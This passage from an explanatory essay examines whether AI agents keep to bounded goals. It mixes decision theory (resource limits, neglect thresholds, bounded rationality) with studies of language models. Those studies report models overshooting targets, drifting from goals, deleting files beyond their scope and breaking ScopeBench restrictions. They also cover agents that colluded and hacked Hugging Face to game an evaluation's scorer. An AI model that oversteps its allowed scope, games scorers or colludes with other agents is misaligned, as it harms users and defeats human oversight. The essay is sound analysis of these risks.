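Whether the agent accepts the loss depends on where the designers put the limit. If the limit is only a rule on permitted actions, the agent has a much stronger reason to delete it than when a second battery raised its chance from 97% to 99%. If the limit is part of the goal, a tray saved with stolen batteries scores 0, the same as a lost tray. As the rival grows, the difference in expected score between keeping the limit and breaking it shrinks to 0.01. A perfect agent would still keep the limit, but one whose choices may be off by 0.01 could do either. Once defeat is certain, both options score 0, so even a perfect agent has no reason to prefer keeping the limit.

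Designers could fix this by making a breach score worse than a failure, say −1. The agent would then prefer a loss to a breach by at least 1 point, however strong the rival became, and it would want any successor to have the same preference. But the lower score would also give the agent a new danger to guard against, because someone could threaten to charge its battery.

The other choice is to let the agent exceed R0 in self-defence. This makes the agent's size depend on the size of its rivals, even though the exception seems reasonable. Suppose two agents both have this exception, and each may acquire enough to stay 10% ahead of the other. Each then looks like a growing rival to the other. After 25 increases, the larger has almost eleven times what it started with, and after 50 it has 117 times. Neither has broken a rule or changed its goal. Reflective stability doesn't help, because the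 limit each agent preserves no longer restricts its growth.

Even an agent that strictly keeps to R0 has the troubling option of attacking early. In the first hour, the rival has a tenth of the agent's resources, and the agent could use its own bending tool to disable the rival. A resource limit makes this more attractive, because the agent won't be able to defend itself later. To prevent an early attack, the designers would have to penalise the damage itself, with something like an impact penalty.

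The neglect threshold can make the agent's timing worse. Let τ be one in a million again, and suppose the agent starts out with no sign of a rival. It estimates a 1 in 40,000 chance that signs of one will appear, and a 2% chance that a rival showing such signs will take the tray. The combined chance is one in two million, which is below τ, so the agent ignores the danger. If the signs do appear, the chance jumps to 2% and the agent wants to act, but R0 may no longer be enough. Its earlier self would have objected to any response with drawbacks, since it counted the drawbacks but not the danger. If it could rewrite its later self, it might freeze the list of dangers it ignored at the start, as an agent with a sliding horizon would fix its deadline. The frozen list would be consistent, but the agent would then do nothing as the rival grew.

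The safest response is probably to accept the loss but report the threat. R0 includes permissions, and one of them could let the agent report a growing rival to the people in charge, who aren't limited to one coil of wire and one battery. The agent could then stay within its own limit without leaving the tray undefended. This works only if the people can stop the rival in time and the agent reports honestly, and an agent that can get help by reporting danger has a reason to exaggerate it.

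## Which threats does a reasoner with limited computation miss?

The neglect threshold, τ, is a rule that designers write into an agent, but every real agent also overlooks dangers because it can't think about everything. If limits on computation already kept alien invasions out of the paperclip agent's plans, its designers might not need τ. Whether they could rely on this depends on which dangers a limited reasoner overlooks and whether it would still overlook them on a faster computer.

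### The best program for the machine

A perfectly rational agent would maximise expected utility at every instant. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no such agent can exist outside trivial environments, because it takes time to compute which action to choose. A chess program that is certain to find the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

The economist Herbert Simon made decision-making with limited time and limited powers of deliberation a subject of study, and called it bounded rationality. He worked mainly on satisficing designs, which stop deliberating once they find a good enough solution. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described a different ideal, in which an agent maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. But according to Russell and Subramanian, finding the best way to deliberate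 is also a computation, often a harder one than the original decision.

Their own proposal, bounded optimality, is a standard for programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if, of all the programs its machine could run, it runs the one that would do best in its environment. The agent doesn't need to know that its program is the best, because its designers can work that out beforehand.

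Suppose a workshop robot repeats the same job. It earns 1 point for each job it finishes, but one of three faults may ruin a job: a snag in the wire (a 20% chance), a low battery (5%) or a falling shelf (0.01%). At most one fault occurs per job. The robot can prevent any fault it checks for, but each check takes time, which lowers its score.

| Cost of one check | No checks | Wire only | Wire and battery | All three |
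|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | **0.85** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.9489 | **0.9979** | 0.9970 |
| 0.00001 | 0.75 | 0.9499 | 0.99988 | **0.99997** |

On the slowest machine, the best program checks only the wire. It never considers the shelf, because its designers knew how rarely shelves fall and left that check out. On a machine 100 times faster, the best program also checks the battery, and on one 10,000 times faster it checks everything.

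Icard (2023) stresses in *Resource Rationality* that such conclusions are conditional. They state the best an agent can do, given its constraints and a standard for doing well. So "ignore the shelf" is good advice for the slow robot only while it stays slow.

Russell and Subramanian mention a game theory result in which a machine's limits change its behaviour more dramatically. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfect reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, their only equilibrium is betrayal. But according to Neyman's theorem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 1994, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are machines with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds. Designers who watched two such machines cooperate might attribute the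 cooperation to the machines' goals, even though it depended on their small memories.

### Paying for attention

Like any defence, a check is worth including only if the fault's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause, L, is greater than the value of the resources the check uses, c. The robot therefore ignores any fault with a probability below c/L. If thinking takes a hundredth of the resources, c falls by a factor of 100, and so does this threshold. Raising L by a factor of 100 lowers the threshold by the same amount.

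Economists have modeled limited attention in more detail. In Christopher Sims's "rational inattention" model, taking in information reduces an agent's payoff. Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, notes that in a basic decision problem, Sims's agent reduces its response to every factor by the same proportion, so it would underreact to a rare danger but wouldn't ignore it. Gabaix wanted a model in which people ignore most factors completely, since someone deciding how much to spend could in principle consider even interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazon forest.

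Gabaix's agent gives each factor an amount of attention, m, between 0 and 1. It then acts as if the factor had moved only that fraction of the way from its usual value. In the simplest version, with independent factors, the agent chooses

m = 1 − κ/(b²σ²), or 0 if that is negative.

Here σ² is the factor's variance, b is how much the best action changes per unit of the factor, and κ is the penalty on attention. The agent ignores a factor if b²σ² is at or below κ. With κ = 0, the agent is perfectly rational.

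Suppose the paperclip agent must decide how much battery charge to hold in reserve. A cold night requires 10 extra units, and other nights require none. If cold nights have probability p, the variance is 100 × p × (1 − p). With b = 1 and κ = 1, the agent ignores the cold when p is below about 1% and makes 79% of the right adjustment when p is 5%. If κ falls to 0.01, the probability threshold again falls 100-fold, to about 0.01%. At a fixed probability of 1%, the smallest extra need the agent considers falls only 10-fold, from 10 units to 1, because the variance depends on the square of that need.

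When Gabaix's agent ignores a factor, it substitutes a default value, typically the average, rather than treating the factor as absent. Suppose each night has a 1% chance of being cold, and a cold night takes an extra 10 units. An agent that ignores the cold reserves an extra 0.1 units every night, even when the forecast is for snow. Preparing for the average may be good enough for a common nuisance, but it is nearly useless against a rare danger, since an extra 0.1 units won't get the agent through a cold night.

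Some evidence suggests that people's attention is partial in this way. Gabaix cites research in which shoppers responded to taxes with a weight of 0.35, where 1 would be full attention. One study of car buyers found a weight of 0.72 on fuel prices, though another couldn't rule out full attention. This evidence concerns everyday purchases, and the mathematics also suits them better than disasters, because the model approximates the harm from inattention near ordinary conditions and is exact only for simple, quadratic utility functions.

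Which threats the agent misses also depends on how it divides up the world. If a thousand independent factors each have half the importance needed to get its attention, the agent ignores them all, although together they have 500 times the importance needed. Gabaix treats this dependence on framing as a realistic feature of people. It would be a bad feature in a safety limit, because a tray can be lost to a thousand dangers that are each negligible.

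### Ten imagined futures

An agent can also save effort by imagining a few possible outcomes and acting on those. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) starts from the finding that people often seem to decide this way, using only one or a few samples from the relevant probability distribution. It argues that this can be the best policy when sampling takes time.

An agent can sometimes get more done by considering fewer possibilities, even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose a robot sorts coils of wire, and its evidence about each coil makes steel 70% likely and copper 30% likely. If it draws one possibility at random with those probabilities and sorts the coil accordingly, it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Drawing three samples and following the majority raises this to 61%, and with many more samples it approaches 70%. If handling a coil takes ten seconds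 and each sample takes one second, the robot correctly sorts about 190 coils an hour with one sample, 170 with three and 23 with a hundred. If each sample takes a hundredth of a second instead, the robot correctly sorts more coils an hour with a hundred samples than with one.

A few samples are enough for sorting wire, but they will probably miss rare dangers. An event with probability 0.01 has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of not appearing in ten samples.

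| Probability of the danger | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 1,000 samples | Samples for an even chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% | about 690,000 |

With 100 times as many samples, the agent is as likely to miss a danger of 1 in 10,000 as it previously was to miss one of 1 in 100. On a fixed computing budget, the probability below which it is likely to miss a danger falls in proportion to the computation each sample takes, much as the attention threshold does.

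This holds only if the agent can simulate the danger. If its only samples are events it has experienced, a faster computer won't give it more. A danger with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in the workshop each night has a 37% chance of not occurring in a hundred nights, and the agent's records would then contain no example of it, however carefully the agent analysed them.

Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people tend to give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn about them from experience, but too much when someone describes the odds (cited in Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018, *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*). One explanation for the neglect is that people learn from small samples. Bees also seem to neglect rare outcomes because they judge flowers from only a few visits.

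### Why a good sampler dwells on disasters

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that an agent with time to sample only a few possible outcomes shouldn't sample them in proportion to their probability. Their example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. Playing has a 5/6 chance of a thrill worth 1 point and a 1/6 chance of death, worth minus a billion points. An agent that samples by probability needs 51 samples to have a 99.99% chance of imagining death at least once and declining to play.

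Riding a motorcycle without a helmet is a harder case. If the ride has a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss, and nothing else at stake is worth more than a point, the expected loss is about 1,000 points. Yet an agent that samples outcomes according to their probability would need almost 700,000 samples for even a 50% chance of considering the crash, so it would nearly always ride.

The solution comes from a statistical method called importance sampling, in which the sampler deliberately draws some outcomes too often and then gives them less weight in the average. Lieder and colleagues start from the distribution that minimises the variance of the estimate, which draws each outcome with a frequency proportional to

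p × |Δu − E[Δu]|.

Here p is the outcome's probability, Δu is how much better or worse the outcome makes acting than not acting, and E[Δu] is the average of Δu. Before the agent knows anything about this average, it can use zero in its place. If it then samples a single outcome to consider, it will draw death in Russian roulette more than 99.99% of the time, and the motorcycle crash at least 99.85% of the time.

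The method exaggerates the danger. After one sample, the agent values roulette at minus a billion, about six times worse than the true average. It would need about 200 million samples, on average, to draw the harmless outcome once and correct the estimate. But the agent would decline the game at either value. Lieder and colleagues argue that the bias is worthwhile, because an unbiased estimate from a few samples would vary so much that the agent would often choose wrongly.

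They tested the idea on people in several ways:

- They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme people rated an event, the more they tended to overestimate it, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder by a factor of about 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. Extreme events were also usually rare, however, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.
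- An earlier experiment by Madan and colleagues does separate them. People repeatedly chose between doors, some of which gave either an extreme or a moderate number of points with equal probability. The extreme result came to mind first more often, although both were equally common.
- In 60 problems from a prediction competition, people chose between gambles with stated odds. The model predicted how often they would take the risky option better than cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of such choices, but not as well as the competition's winner.

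This is good evidence that extremity affects memory and choice, but the evidence that people make the best use of limited computation is weaker. The best-fitting number of samples ranged from one to ten across tests and versions of the model. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that without an independent measure of the resources the brain uses for each sample, they can show only that the biases could be rational.

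The formula implies that an efficient agent with unlimited stakes would mostly consider catastrophes, and that capping its utility would let it think mostly about ordinary matters such as its wire. The experiments didn't address this. Suppose the paperclip agent is comparing two plans that differ by 0.01 points with a probability of one half, and one plan also has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the tray. If the tray is worth 1 point, the disaster gets a weight of 0.000001 and the ordinary difference gets 0.005, so only about one sample in 5,000 concerns the disaster. If the same disaster took away a billion points, nearly every sample would concern it.

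### Dangers the agent has never thought of

An agent can't attend to, simulate or remember a danger it has never thought of. Economists call this unawareness. It differs from assigning the danger a low probability, because the danger isn't on the agent's list of possibilities.

Suppose the paperclip agent gives a power cut a probability of 1% and a falling shelf 0.5%, and then learns that the caretaker sometimes clears the benches in the morning. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such discoveries, called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If the agent gives the caretaker 2%, the probability of a power cut drops to 0.98% and that of a falling shelf to 0.49%. The rule doesn't determine the 2%, and it applies only after the agent has discovered the new threat.

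The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that an agent can also reason beforehand about what it may be unaware of, by induction from past surprises. If 3 of the last 20 trays were lost to something that wasn't on the list at the time, the agent might reasonably expect a similar surprise with about 15% of future trays. They connect this with the precautionary principle, which they treat as a rule of thumb that favours options less exposed to unpleasant surprises.

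That advice could make the paperclip agent either more modest or less modest. If surprises mostly come from unfamiliar actions, the agent should stay at its bench and bend wire as it always has. If they mostly come from outside the agent, it needs protection that works against dangers it can't identify. A spare battery, a second tray and control of the door would help, and so would nearly everything else on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. An agent that suspects its list of threats is incomplete can therefore have a better reason to gather general-purpose resources than one that thinks it knows every danger.

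A neglect threshold wouldn't remove this reason, because "something I haven't thought of" has a probability of 15%, even though each unknown danger might fall far below τ if the agent could describe it.

### Estimating a danger in order to ignore it

The agent must think of alien invasions and estimate their probability before it can know that one before noon is less likely than one in a million. So the threshold τ can save the agent the effort of defending against unlikely threats, but it can't by itself save the effort of thinking about them. Choosing which dangers to think about by weighing effort against benefit has the same problem, because the agent can't know how useful it is to examine a danger without some idea of what it would find. Even if examining each danger takes a fixed amount of effort, 20 possible dangers give the agent more than a million combinations to choose from.

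Gabaix calls this Simon's infinite regress and stops it by assuming that the agent already has a rough sense of which factors matter and chooses what to attend to using a simplified picture of the problem. He compares this to fast, unconscious intuition selecting what to bring to conscious thought. Lieder and colleagues face a similar problem, because their ideal sampler requires the very average it is meant to estimate. They let it use the average from similar past decisions instead. In bounded optimality, the designers make the estimates rather than the agent.

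These are all reasonable ways to stop the regress, but they make the agent depend on a rough estimate that it doesn't check. Suppose it takes an hour to study a danger carefully and a second to guess its probability, and the guess can be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If the agent studies only dangers whose guessed probability is above one in a million, it may ignore one whose true probability is nearly one in ten thousand. To catch every danger whose true probability is above one in a million, it would have to study all those with a guessed probability above one in a hundred million. The agent is therefore most likely to miss dangers whose probability it greatly underestimates, and these needn't be the strangest ones.

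The regress also shows how τ differs from overlooking a threat. An agent that applies τ to an invasion has thought of the invasion but follows a rule against planning for it. If it dropped the rule, it could start planning at once, whereas an agent that had never thought of the invasion would first have to discover it.

### What a more capable agent would still miss

None of these researchers studied how neglect changes as a single agent becomes more capable, so the following answers are inferences from their models.

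| Why the agent neglects a danger | If computation becomes 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|
| Thinking about it costs too much | The probability threshold falls 100-fold |
| A few simulated futures don't include it | The same chance of missing it now applies to dangers about 100 times rarer |
| It hasn't happened in the agent's experience | No change without more observations or someone else's account |
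| The agent has never conceived of it | May shrink if the agent uses the computation to look for new possibilities |
| A rule or the agent's goal excludes it | No change while the agent keeps the rule or goal |

An agent's neglect of threats is least dependable when it comes from limited computation. A designer who tests the paperclip agent on a slow computer and finds that it never considers the smoke alarm or a rival robot has learned little about how it will behave after an upgrade. More computation could also make the agent give some dangers less weight, since a sampler that exaggerates disasters does so less as it draws more samples.

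An agent might remain unaware of some threats even as it becomes more capable. It can read about other people's disasters and think of other possible threats itself, but if it also enters unfamiliar places or builds new machines, it may face new dangers as fast as it learns about existing ones.

Faster computation doesn't always reduce what an agent gives up by thinking, because that depends on what else it could do with the time. If a robot that makes as many clips as possible becomes 100 times faster at both bending and thinking, it still gives up the same number of clips for each thought. The ten-clip agent has more time to think because its goal is small. If it fills its tray by ten o'clock and the deadline is noon, it can think for two hours without giving up anything it values. With no penalty for computation, its attention threshold falls to zero, and it can spend those hours considering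 ever less likely threats.

Designers could make thinking use up resources again by including computation in R0, the agent's initial resources, but the effect depends on the unit. A budget of one hour allows 100 times as much computation on a computer that is 100 times faster. A budget of ten million processor cycles doesn't grow with the hardware, although a better algorithm could still examine more dangers in the same number of cycles. Even then, the budget only limits how many dangers the agent finds. The cap on its utility and the penalty for its actions determine whether it takes the smoke alarm's battery to guard against one of them.

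## Do today's AI systems keep to bounded tasks?

The agents in the theorems choose the best plan, or nearly the best, according to a utility function that somebody wrote down. Developers of a language model such as Claude or GPT instead train a network to predict text and then reinforce the behaviour they like, and they can only partly tell what goals result. A user then gives the model a bounded task in words, such as tidying one folder. The limit is an instruction, which the model may misinterpret or give little weight.

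Experiments on these models are therefore weak evidence about whether an ideal agent whose goal is to make ten paperclips would recount them forever. They are better evidence about whether training produces goals with the intended limits, and whether models keep to a limit given only as an instruction.

### Keeping a quantity at its target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. At each of 100 steps, the quantity changed at random and the model typed how much to add. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. It could see the whole history, including its rewards.

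Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities they sometimes kept one near its target of 100 and drove the other far past it. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about forty steps, then let the second quantity climb, and that quantity finished 227 units above the target. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount until the quantity was almost 11,000 above the target. At step 99, it earned 325 points for what it added and lost 109,840 for the overshoot.

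In another task, the models had ten units per step to divide between two objectives, each of which gave smaller returns the more units it had already received. Both models tended to put everything into one objective. Telling the models that they needed to balance the two helped, but the failures still occurred.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble runaway optimisation, though they make no claim about the mechanism. One of their hypotheses is that the models were imitating their own earlier answers. This seems to fit the worst run better than a desire for more, because the model's previous answers were in its context and 30 is the obvious continuation of 15, 20, 25. But it doesn't explain why the models had so little trouble with a single quantity.

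The study is small, with ten runs per model on each task, and it reports no overall failure rates. Neither model is close to today's best. Still, the models had the target and feedback on how overshooting affected their score. The cause of the overshooting also matters less to the person paying, because an agent that keeps enlarging its orders out of habit can spend as much as one that is trying to get as much as possible.

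### Drifting away from a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments for a fictional firm. The instructions gave each model one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation gave it reasons to pursue a conflicting goal, including news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy clients, without ever instructing it to switch. Drift scores ran from 0, meaning the model invested as it did without pressure, to 1, the strongest possible drift.

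When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits. Telling a model that this was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. The emails worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for example by arguing that a change of strategy would help pension funds.

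The models drifted from profit towards lower emissions as well as the other way, so this isn't a general pull towards resources. Another experiment comes closer to goal expansion. The model's real goal was to cut emissions, but it had to pursue profit as a means to that goal until the fund reached a certain size, then switch back. The experiment tested whether it would come to treat profit as its final goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned investment in 240 runs, some with as many as 64 such steps, although in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell the stocks it already held.

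Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with a single meaningless message of the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the period but replaced the model's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

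In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models, nearly all of which kept to their goal under pressure. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

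Some of this was probably confusion, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt specified that its budget included the stocks it already held. But inherited drift could be a serious problem for agents that take over one another's unfinished work. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such drift, because their agent's policy changes only when the agent chooses a new one. In the trading simulation, a model's behaviour changed because of what was in its context, without any decision to change.

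### When the scope is an instruction

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents do more than users ask. In one scenario, a user makes a harmless request for an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and an old-looking file with the only copy of important login details. Three of the four coding products they tested deleted the file.

They ran 76 scenarios in Anthropic's Claude Code, a program that lets a model work on a user's computer. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt had a section stating what the user had consented to.

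| Model running in Claude Code | Exceeded its scope when the prompt stated it | Exceeded its scope when the prompt didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Most of the overstepping in this test therefore seems to come from misjudging what the user would allow. The effect may be smaller in general, since for GLM-4.6 it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios.

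The software around the model made an even larger difference. In the full set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 of the automatic judge's verdicts, about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

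A clear instruction doesn't help if the agent understands the limit and crosses it anyway. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 30 simulated security checks of web applications. In each, the agent could reach its objective only by doing something its instructions prohibited. Eight models attempted every task both with and without the restriction.

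The paperclip agent was in a similar position once its rival had grown too strong to beat within the agent's limits. The models broke the restriction in 558 of 1,440 restricted runs, or 39%. In the other runs, they either held back or never got far enough to break it.

More capable models didn't consistently go out of scope more often. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the unrestricted runs and stayed in scope in 70% of the restricted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71% but stayed in scope in only 34%. Trinity Large Thinking stayed in scope most often, in 87% of its restricted runs, but completed only 12% of the unrestricted ones.

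The agents submitted the forbidden answer in 227 of the 558 violations. In another 46, they found the answer but didn't submit it. Caldwell and colleagues repeatedly saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope and then search for a permitted solution until they ran out of turns. An agent trying only to finish the task would have submitted the answer. These agents seem to have been trying both to finish the task and to respect the limit, but they took account of the limit only after breaking it.

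Ordinary work usually has a permitted way to finish, so users should see lower violation rates than these in practice. The AI judge that looked for violations was also too strict, since an expert confirmed only 36 of 50 that it flagged. Correcting for this raises Sonnet 4.6's rate of staying in scope only from 34% to 38%. The tasks also resemble a hacking competition, and models that noticed this might have been more or less careful than usual.

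### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

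The agents' motive was apparently narrow. According to noze's summary of the findings, they wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote that the agents developed a way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

If this is right, the incident didn't require an open-ended goal. A good score on an evaluation is a limited target, but the agents came to use hundreds of other agents and another company's computers to reach it. This resembles Bostrom's infrastructure profusion on a small scale. The agents could still improve their chances of success, and apparently none of their other priorities was strong enough to stop them.

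The evidence about motive is uncertain, partly because 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, according to noze. It is also unclear why the agents tended to act this way. According to The Decoder, METR would like a full investigation to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Which explanation fits?

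If agents overstep because they misread their permissions, stating the limit should mostly stop them. It did in the paired coding tests, so misunderstanding is a good explanation for many coding accidents. It is a poor explanation for most of the ScopeBench violations, because a formal list of rules worked no better overall there than a casual request.

Reward hacking fits the Hugging Face case best, because the agents directed so much of their effort at the scorer. Goal expansion is still possible alongside it, because it describes how far the agents went rather than what they were trying to get, and they seem to have done both.

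The design of the tests may explain some results. The BioBlue models had to repeat nearly the same small task a hundred times, and no ScopeBench task could be finished within its rules. But agents have also caused damage outside tests. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one running in Cursor, a code editor, that erased a company's database and its backups in 2026. Both incidents look more like careless mistakes than attempts to pursue larger goals.

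There is much less evidence that any of these systems had an open-ended goal. A good test would offer an agent resources that are useless for its current task but useful for almost anything else. An agent with a small goal would have no reason to take them. Qu and colleagues come close to this in some scenarios, where they record whether an agent gathers login details it doesn't need. GLM-4.6 in OpenHands overstepped in only 4.5% of runs. Gathering these details was among its most common kinds of overstepping, but an agent might read them out of thoroughness.

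### How training could produce an open-ended goal

The most direct way to train an agent that doesn't keep to bounded tasks is to give it a reward with no stopping point. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Developers could repeat this mistake on a larger scale by training models on long tasks in which more work always earns a little more reward.

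A model could also learn an open-ended goal from tasks that all have an end, just as it could learn a goal that extends beyond the training episode. If every training task called for ten paperclips, a model with the goal of making as many as the task allowed would behave the same as one with the goal of making ten. But an open-ended goal would have to perform better in training than simpler habits, and any penalty for wasted effort would make that less likely.

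Human writing is another possible source of unbounded goals, since it includes many people who want ever more money or power, and fictional machines that want to take over the world. A model that learned to imitate such characters might act on their goals once it had the means. Users may also supply an open-ended goal, for example by telling a capable agent to make a company as profitable as possible. The agent could pursue that goal without limit even if it had no hidden desires.

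The main reason for doubt is that current models usually finish a task and stop. They behave more like satisficers than like the agent Bostrom imagined, which keeps recounting its paperclips because it can never be certain that there are ten. But they may stop because they lose track of long tasks, not because the result is good enough. If so, a more capable model with the same goals might continue for much longer, as the Hugging Face agents did.

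Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out in 2025, helps explain why good behaviour in training doesn't settle the question. Training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that it rewards. At least three kinds of AI could therefore do well:

- one that wants the reward itself
- one that has some other long-term goal and earns reward as a way of gaining influence
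- one with a mixture of drives that together happen to produce rewarded behaviour.

All three AIs might put exactly ten clips on the tray during training. With more freedom, the reward-seeker might tamper with the scorer, and the AI with a long-term goal might wait for a chance to gain power. The third AI has a mixture of drives, and its behavior would depend on which ones the situation triggered. The Hugging Face agents most resemble the reward-seeker, and the drifting traders most resemble the mixture, but neither resemblance is strong enough to establish what goals the models had.

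### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The September 2025 version requires agents to act within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers the sub-goals an agent may pursue, acceptable side effects and spending, and when the agent must pause for approval. The scope must also include a time limit or other stopping condition, after which the agent stops unless an authorised user extends it. The document forbids models from adopting additional goals such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials.

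These rules limit an agent's time and resources much as T and R0 do, but they have no equivalent of the neglect threshold, τ. They also depend on the agent understanding the agreement the same way the user does, which many of the coding agents failed to do.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgement. Under it, Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways, and should be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, it should report this rather than get around a restriction. If no human seems to be aware that a process is still running, Claude may bring the work to an orderly close.

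ScopeBench tests almost directly whether agents follow the advice to report failure, because they could not complete any of the tasks without breaking the restriction. Before the correction for the strict judge, Claude Opus 4.8 broke the restriction in 54 of its 180 restricted runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 118.

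## What does restricting an AI's scope cost?

The scope cost of a limit is what people lose or spend by keeping an AI to a limited task, time, budget or set of concerns. The limits in ScopeBench made tasks impossible. Few real limits do that, but most have some scope cost, and the higher it is, the more tempted developers and users are to loosen the limit.

Suppose a company uses paperclip agents to fill 1,000 trays a month, and each full tray brings in $10. The company can estimate its scope cost in four parts:

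- Output forgone because the limits forbid better plans. The agents fill 97% of the trays. If they could buy spare batteries they would fill 99%, which would bring in another $200 a month. If the batteries would cost $60, the limit costs $140. Plans to steal batteries don't count, because the company wouldn't want the agents to carry them out anyway.
- Losses from threats left unguarded. Suppose the agents ignore a 1 in 5,000 monthly chance of a fire that would do $200,000 of damage. A sensor that prevented half of these fires would save $20 a month on average and cost $5, so ignoring fires costs $15. The company has to add up all the dangers its agents ignore, including those that look negligible one at a time.
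- The overhead of checking and approval. Forty reviews at $8 each cost $320. The time agents spend waiting for an answer belongs here too.
- Ground lost to less restricted rivals. If a faster competitor takes 2% of the remaining customers every month, the company loses about $200 a month at first, but more than $2,000 a month after a year.

Lost output, unguarded fires and reviews come to $475 a month, about 5% of the company's income. The loss to rivals soon exceeds that and is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what the rivals do. The company has to compare the total with the damage the limits prevent.

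### How often to check

The overhead depends heavily on how often people check the work. If a task needs 100 hours of an agent's time and is split into episodes, each followed by a one-hour review, then one-hour episodes add 100 hours of review, ten-hour episodes add 10 and fifty-hour episodes add 2.

But longer episodes give mistakes more time to do damage. Suppose the agent makes one mistake per 100 hours on average, and every hour it goes unnoticed adds two hours of repairs. On average, a mistake happens halfway through an episode, goes unnoticed for h/2 hours and takes h hours to repair, so the extra time adds up to 100/h + h hours.

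| Length of episode (h) | Hours of review | Expected hours of repair | Total extra hours | Most repair one mistake can need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 1 | 101 | 2 hours |
| 10 hours | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 hours |
| 50 hours | 2 | 50 | 52 | 100 hours |

Ten hours is the best episode length here, but shorter episodes are better if damage grows faster. If repair time starts at one hour and doubles every hour, a mistake made at the start of an episode takes 2 hours to repair after one hour, 1,024 after ten and about 10¹⁵ after fifty. The best length is then about five hours. If the agent can do something irreparable within an hour, reviewing it afterwards won't help, so people have to approve that action before the agent takes it.

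The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only 80%, the average mistake lasts for three quarters of an episode instead of half, and does 50% more damage. Gwern warns in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check an AI's answers less as they use and trust it more. A hundred hurried reviews may therefore catch fewer mistakes than ten careful ones.

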